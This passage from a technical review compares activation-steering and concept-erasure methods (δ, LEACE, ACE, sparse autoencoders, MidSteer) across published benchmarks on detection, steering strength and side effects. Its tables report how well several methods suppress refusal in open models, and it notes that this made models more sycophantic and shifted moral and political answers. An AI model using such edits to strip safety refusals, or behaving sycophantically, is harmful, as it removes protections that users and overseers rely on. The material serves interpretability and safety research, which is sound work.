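In the chest X-ray study by He and colleagues, a linear probe for chest tubes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (chance level) on the data used to fit LEACE. Among new patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers also given the diagnosis still reached 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. Much of the remaining information was nonlinear, since logistic regression reached only 0.606.

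The linear part is unavoidable if the representation is to stay useful for diagnosis. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear readout is higher by d for a collapsed lung, with or without a tube. The difference in diagnoses alone then makes its average 0.77d higher for images with a tube. LEACE must cancel this gap, so at any given diagnosis the readout must be 0.77d lower for images with a tube. As expected, He and colleagues found that after LEACE, a linear probe had more trouble detecting collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated with a tube.

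Their alternative erases the difference in means within each diagnosis and leaves the overall difference in place. It left about as much information about tubes within each diagnosis as LEACE did (an AUROC of 0.767), but a linear probe for collapsed lungs reached an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.731 after LEACE and 0.907 with no edit.

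## Checking the default against other methods

The theorems so far concern linear readouts and distances between activations. Whether δ is a good default also depends on what the model writes after the edit, which several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measured. Together, they test how well a method detects a concept, steers towards it, and leaves the model's other behaviour alone. A method that does one of these well may not do the others well.

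### Detecting a concept

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. About 72 new examples per concept tested whether each method could detect it. Some of the new negatives were deliberately hard, such as texts that used a word related to the concept in a different sense. These are some of the average scores for detection, along with the steering scores discussed below:

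| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| δ | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction by gradient descent, training it jointly to detect and produce the concept.

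δ, the probe and ReFT-r1 showed no statistically significant differences in detection. A classifier that only counts words did nearly as well, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of how the model represents a concept.

Detection scores also predict steering poorly. When Wu and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder's feature by how well it separated the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

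### Steering towards a concept

To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. GPT-4o-mini gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response with 1, 2 and 2 points scores 1.5, and a response with a zero on any criterion scores 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

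On this test δ beat sparse autoencoders, but prompting scored nearly four times as high as δ. Fine-tuning was also well ahead.

The comparison between δ and the probe is the most relevant to Belrose's argument. Both methods detected concepts equally well, but δ steered more than twice as well. Marks and Tegmark found a similar gap for truth, but the edits they compared differed in length. Here each method was used at its own best strength for each concept, so length is less likely to explain the gap.

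In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same ordering with SteerScope, a suite that compares 23 methods on the same two models. They had one language model answer the same instructions with and without each concept, so the two sets of answers no longer differed in author. All single-layer edits were at layer 20. The table gives changes from the unedited model on 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave it the best overall score. Each measure runs from 0 to 2.

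| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance lost | 2B: fluency lost | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance lost | 9B: fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| δ | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
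| Probe | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| δ from random labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A-PSR learns a direction at every layer and adjusts the steering strength for each activation. It made the model express concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it also reduced relevance and fluency more.

On the 9B model, the probe worked best at the largest strength tried, so a wider sweep might have narrowed its gap with δ. On the 2B model, its best strength was well inside the range, and δ still gained almost three times as much as the probe.

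Training a direction on the model's output doesn't reliably beat δ. A vector trained only to make the desired text more likely came last in the tests by Wu and colleagues, with an overall score of 0.001 at layer 20 of the 2B model. In SteerScope, the same kind of vector raised the overall score at that layer by 0.36, compared with 0.22 for δ. On the 9B model, it raised the score by only 0.06, compared with 0.35 for δ.

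#### With few examples

One advantage of δ is that it needs little data, at least on the larger model. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, Yang and colleagues measured these gains in the overall score on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | 24 examples | 144 examples |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| δ | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The two columns come from separate tests with different prompts, so they can only be compared roughly. Still, δ went from well behind LoRA to ahead of it, and nearly level with ReFT-r1. On the 2B model, however, δ's gain fell from 0.22 to 0.03 with 24 examples.

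#### A partial defence of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders may have scored low partly because their features were mislabelled. Another language model wrote the feature descriptions, and a feature with the wrong description will steer towards the wrong concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features of Gemma-2-9B using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They checked how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, discarded features with little apparent effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline of Wu and colleagues, but not as well as prompting.

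Simpler labels explain some of the improvement, since prompting also scored higher on them. They probably don't explain all of it, because the gap between features and prompting in expressing the concept mostly closed.

But Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun δ on the new concepts, so it's unclear whether δ still steers better than a well-labelled feature. Their procedure also picks concepts that the autoencoder represents well, so a researcher who starts with a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

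#### Behaviours instead of topics

Most of the concepts in these benchmarks are things a text can mention. Im and Li tested seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth seeking and accepting correction, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They edited layer 13 with every method and tuned the strength on separate questions. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the model gave the answer that matched the behaviour this much probability:

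| Direction | Average probability |
|---|---|
| δ | 71% |
| Classifier weights | 56% |
| First principal component of the paired differences | 53% |
| First principal component of the activations | 53% |

δ was best on all seven. The result for principal components fits the constructed case described earlier, where they miss a constant shift between the groups. In the real activations for accepting correction, the two groups also differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component.

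The results were less clear when the model wrote free-form answers. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings after adding and subtracting each vector. The classifier's direction had the largest effect on three behaviours and δ on the other four. For accepting correction, the ratings differed by 7.6 points on a ten-point scale with the classifier's direction and by 2.3 with δ. Im and Li used a fixed multiplier of 1 here, so the length of each vector may have affected the ranking.

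Im and Li found that when the unedited model already preferred the answer that matched the behaviour, adding δ reduced the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. The overall improvement came from the other questions. This is a drawback of adding the same vector everywhere, because an activation that already expresses the concept ends up beyond the normal range. ACE should avoid the problem because it moves activations to a target level instead of past it, but the study didn't include ACE.

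### Leaving everything else alone

Yang and colleagues averaged eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal. No activation edit expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. In a million random weightings of the measures, this result held in 99.8% of cases on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model.

Methods that learn an edit by gradient descent generally had a better trade-off than those that, like δ, compute one from activation statistics. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because training gives feedback on the resulting text, whereas nothing in the calculation of δ limits what else the edit changes.

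#### ACE and directional ablation

The *SteeringSafety* benchmark by Siu and colleagues compared ACE, which was not among the 23 methods, with directional ablation along δ, CAA and two methods based on principal components. They measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each edit closed on its target, and divided this by the typical change on all the other datasets. A higher ratio means more effect for the same disruption.

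| Target and method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing refusal: ACE | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| Suppressing refusal: ablation | – | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| Suppressing refusal: CAA | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Reducing bias: ACE | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| Reducing bias: ablation | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| Reducing bias: CAA | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |

ACE had the best ratios for refusal, but ablation beat it on bias in all three models. On Gemma, both made hallucination worse.

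These results don't isolate the value of ACE's reference point. Ablation edited every layer, ACE edited one, and CAA used differently formatted examples and edited fewer tokens. The refusal test also covered only suppression, so it can't confirm that ACE gives the same degree of refusal on different prompts.

The side effects were often hard to predict, though reasoning barely changed. Suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic, and in Llama it also worsened its judgements about everyday morality. Reducing hallucination shifted political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama.

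Siu and colleagues limited these side effects by rejecting any edit that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. Without this filter, the edits worked better on refusal and hallucination, but the side effects often more than doubled.

#### When removing δ is the same as LEACE

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that directional ablation along δ is identical to LEACE if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, meaning that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

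These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the earlier formulas imply that the two edits agree for every activation exactly when the overall mean μ has no component along δ and Σ⁻¹δ is a multiple of δ. In directions orthogonal to δ, the activations can have any mean and covariance.

Gaintseva and colleagues then tested what happens when real activations don't meet the conditions. They tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat using three edits:

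- The plain edit subtracts a multiple of the activation's component along a difference of means. A strength of 1 removes the component and a strength of 2 reverses it.
- The LEACE variant does the same but measures from the mean and adjusts for covariance.
- MidSteer makes the edited activations covary with the toxicity label as the original ones did with the helpfulness label.

A classifier scored toxicity, and a language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the output preserved four unrelated concepts, such as mathematics and politeness.

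| Edit | Strength | Toxicity | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.371 | 8.46 |
| Plain | 3 | 0.369 | 8.45 |
| Plain | 5 | 0.380 | 3.11 |
| LEACE variant | 3 | 0.344 | 8.47 |
| LEACE variant | 5 | 0.346 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 0.309 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 0.281 | 8.48 |

The plain edit did almost nothing at strength 3 and ruined unrelated outputs at strength 5, without reducing toxicity at either. The collapse may come mostly from shifting the mean activation rather than from ignoring covariance. At strength 5, the plain edit multiplies the component along its direction by −4, including whatever part all activations share, while the LEACE variant leaves the mean unchanged. An edit that measures from the mean but ignores covariance would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

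Adjusting for covariance also takes more data. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix from 50,000 samples, compared with 1,000 for the concepts.

### When steering by δ is unreliable

An edit that works on average can fail on many individual prompts. Braun studied this using CAA on 36 behaviour datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable steering will be.

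One check is whether the individual pairs agree with δ. Suppose the change from the negative example to the positive one is (4, 3) in half the pairs and (0, −3) in the other half. Then δ is (2, 0), which matches none of these changes and is perpendicular to half of them. Braun measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between each pair's difference and δ, which is 0.8 for the first half and 0 for the second. Steering was more reliable on datasets with higher cosines.

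Another check is how well the two groups separate along δ, relative to the spread within each group. If they overlap heavily, δ describes a small average difference between otherwise similar groups.

Both findings are correlations in a single model, so they don't prove that disagreement or overlap causes the failures. They are still useful because a researcher can check for disagreement and overlap before steering.

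The difference may vary from pair to pair because a concept takes several forms. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, point out that adding δ turns one group's distribution into the other's only if the two have the same shape. For normal distributions, this means equal covariances. They found that activations for harmful requests form clusters that correspond to different kinds of request.

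Their alternative finds clusters in each group, matches them across groups, and computes a separate shift for each match. Each activation then moves by a weighted average of these shifts, with more weight on those from nearby clusters. In tests, this reduced toxic text more than earlier methods did, without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Some concepts may also need more than one direction because their label covers several distinct things. Siu and colleagues suggest this, without testing it, as a possible explanation for their weak results on hallucination, which includes both contradicting a given text and inventing facts, whereas refusal is closer to a single yes-or-no decision. This explanation wouldn't conflict with the theory of erasure, which holds however varied the examples are. Steering is harder than erasure because the edited activations also have to produce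 the right behaviour.

### What a careful comparison should include

- **A random-label control.** Shuffle the labels, recompute δ and apply the same edit. On Gemma-2-9B, two of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested, AUSteer and spherical steering, improved the overall score no more than this control did.
- **A prompting baseline.** Ask the model for the concept in words, and score the answers in the same way. Comparing δ only with other activation edits can make a weak effect look strong.
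- **A sweep of strengths.** Tune the strength separately for each method, since directions differ in length. If the best value is at the end of the range, as it was for the probe on the 9B model, extend the range.
- **Measures of side effects.** Take them at the strength used for the main result. In the toxicity test by Gaintseva and colleagues, the plain edit looked harmless at strength 3 and destructive at strength 5.
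- **Held-out prompts.** Choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another, including prompts unlike the training data. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to four other languages on the 2B model, δ expressed concepts as strongly as before, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled.
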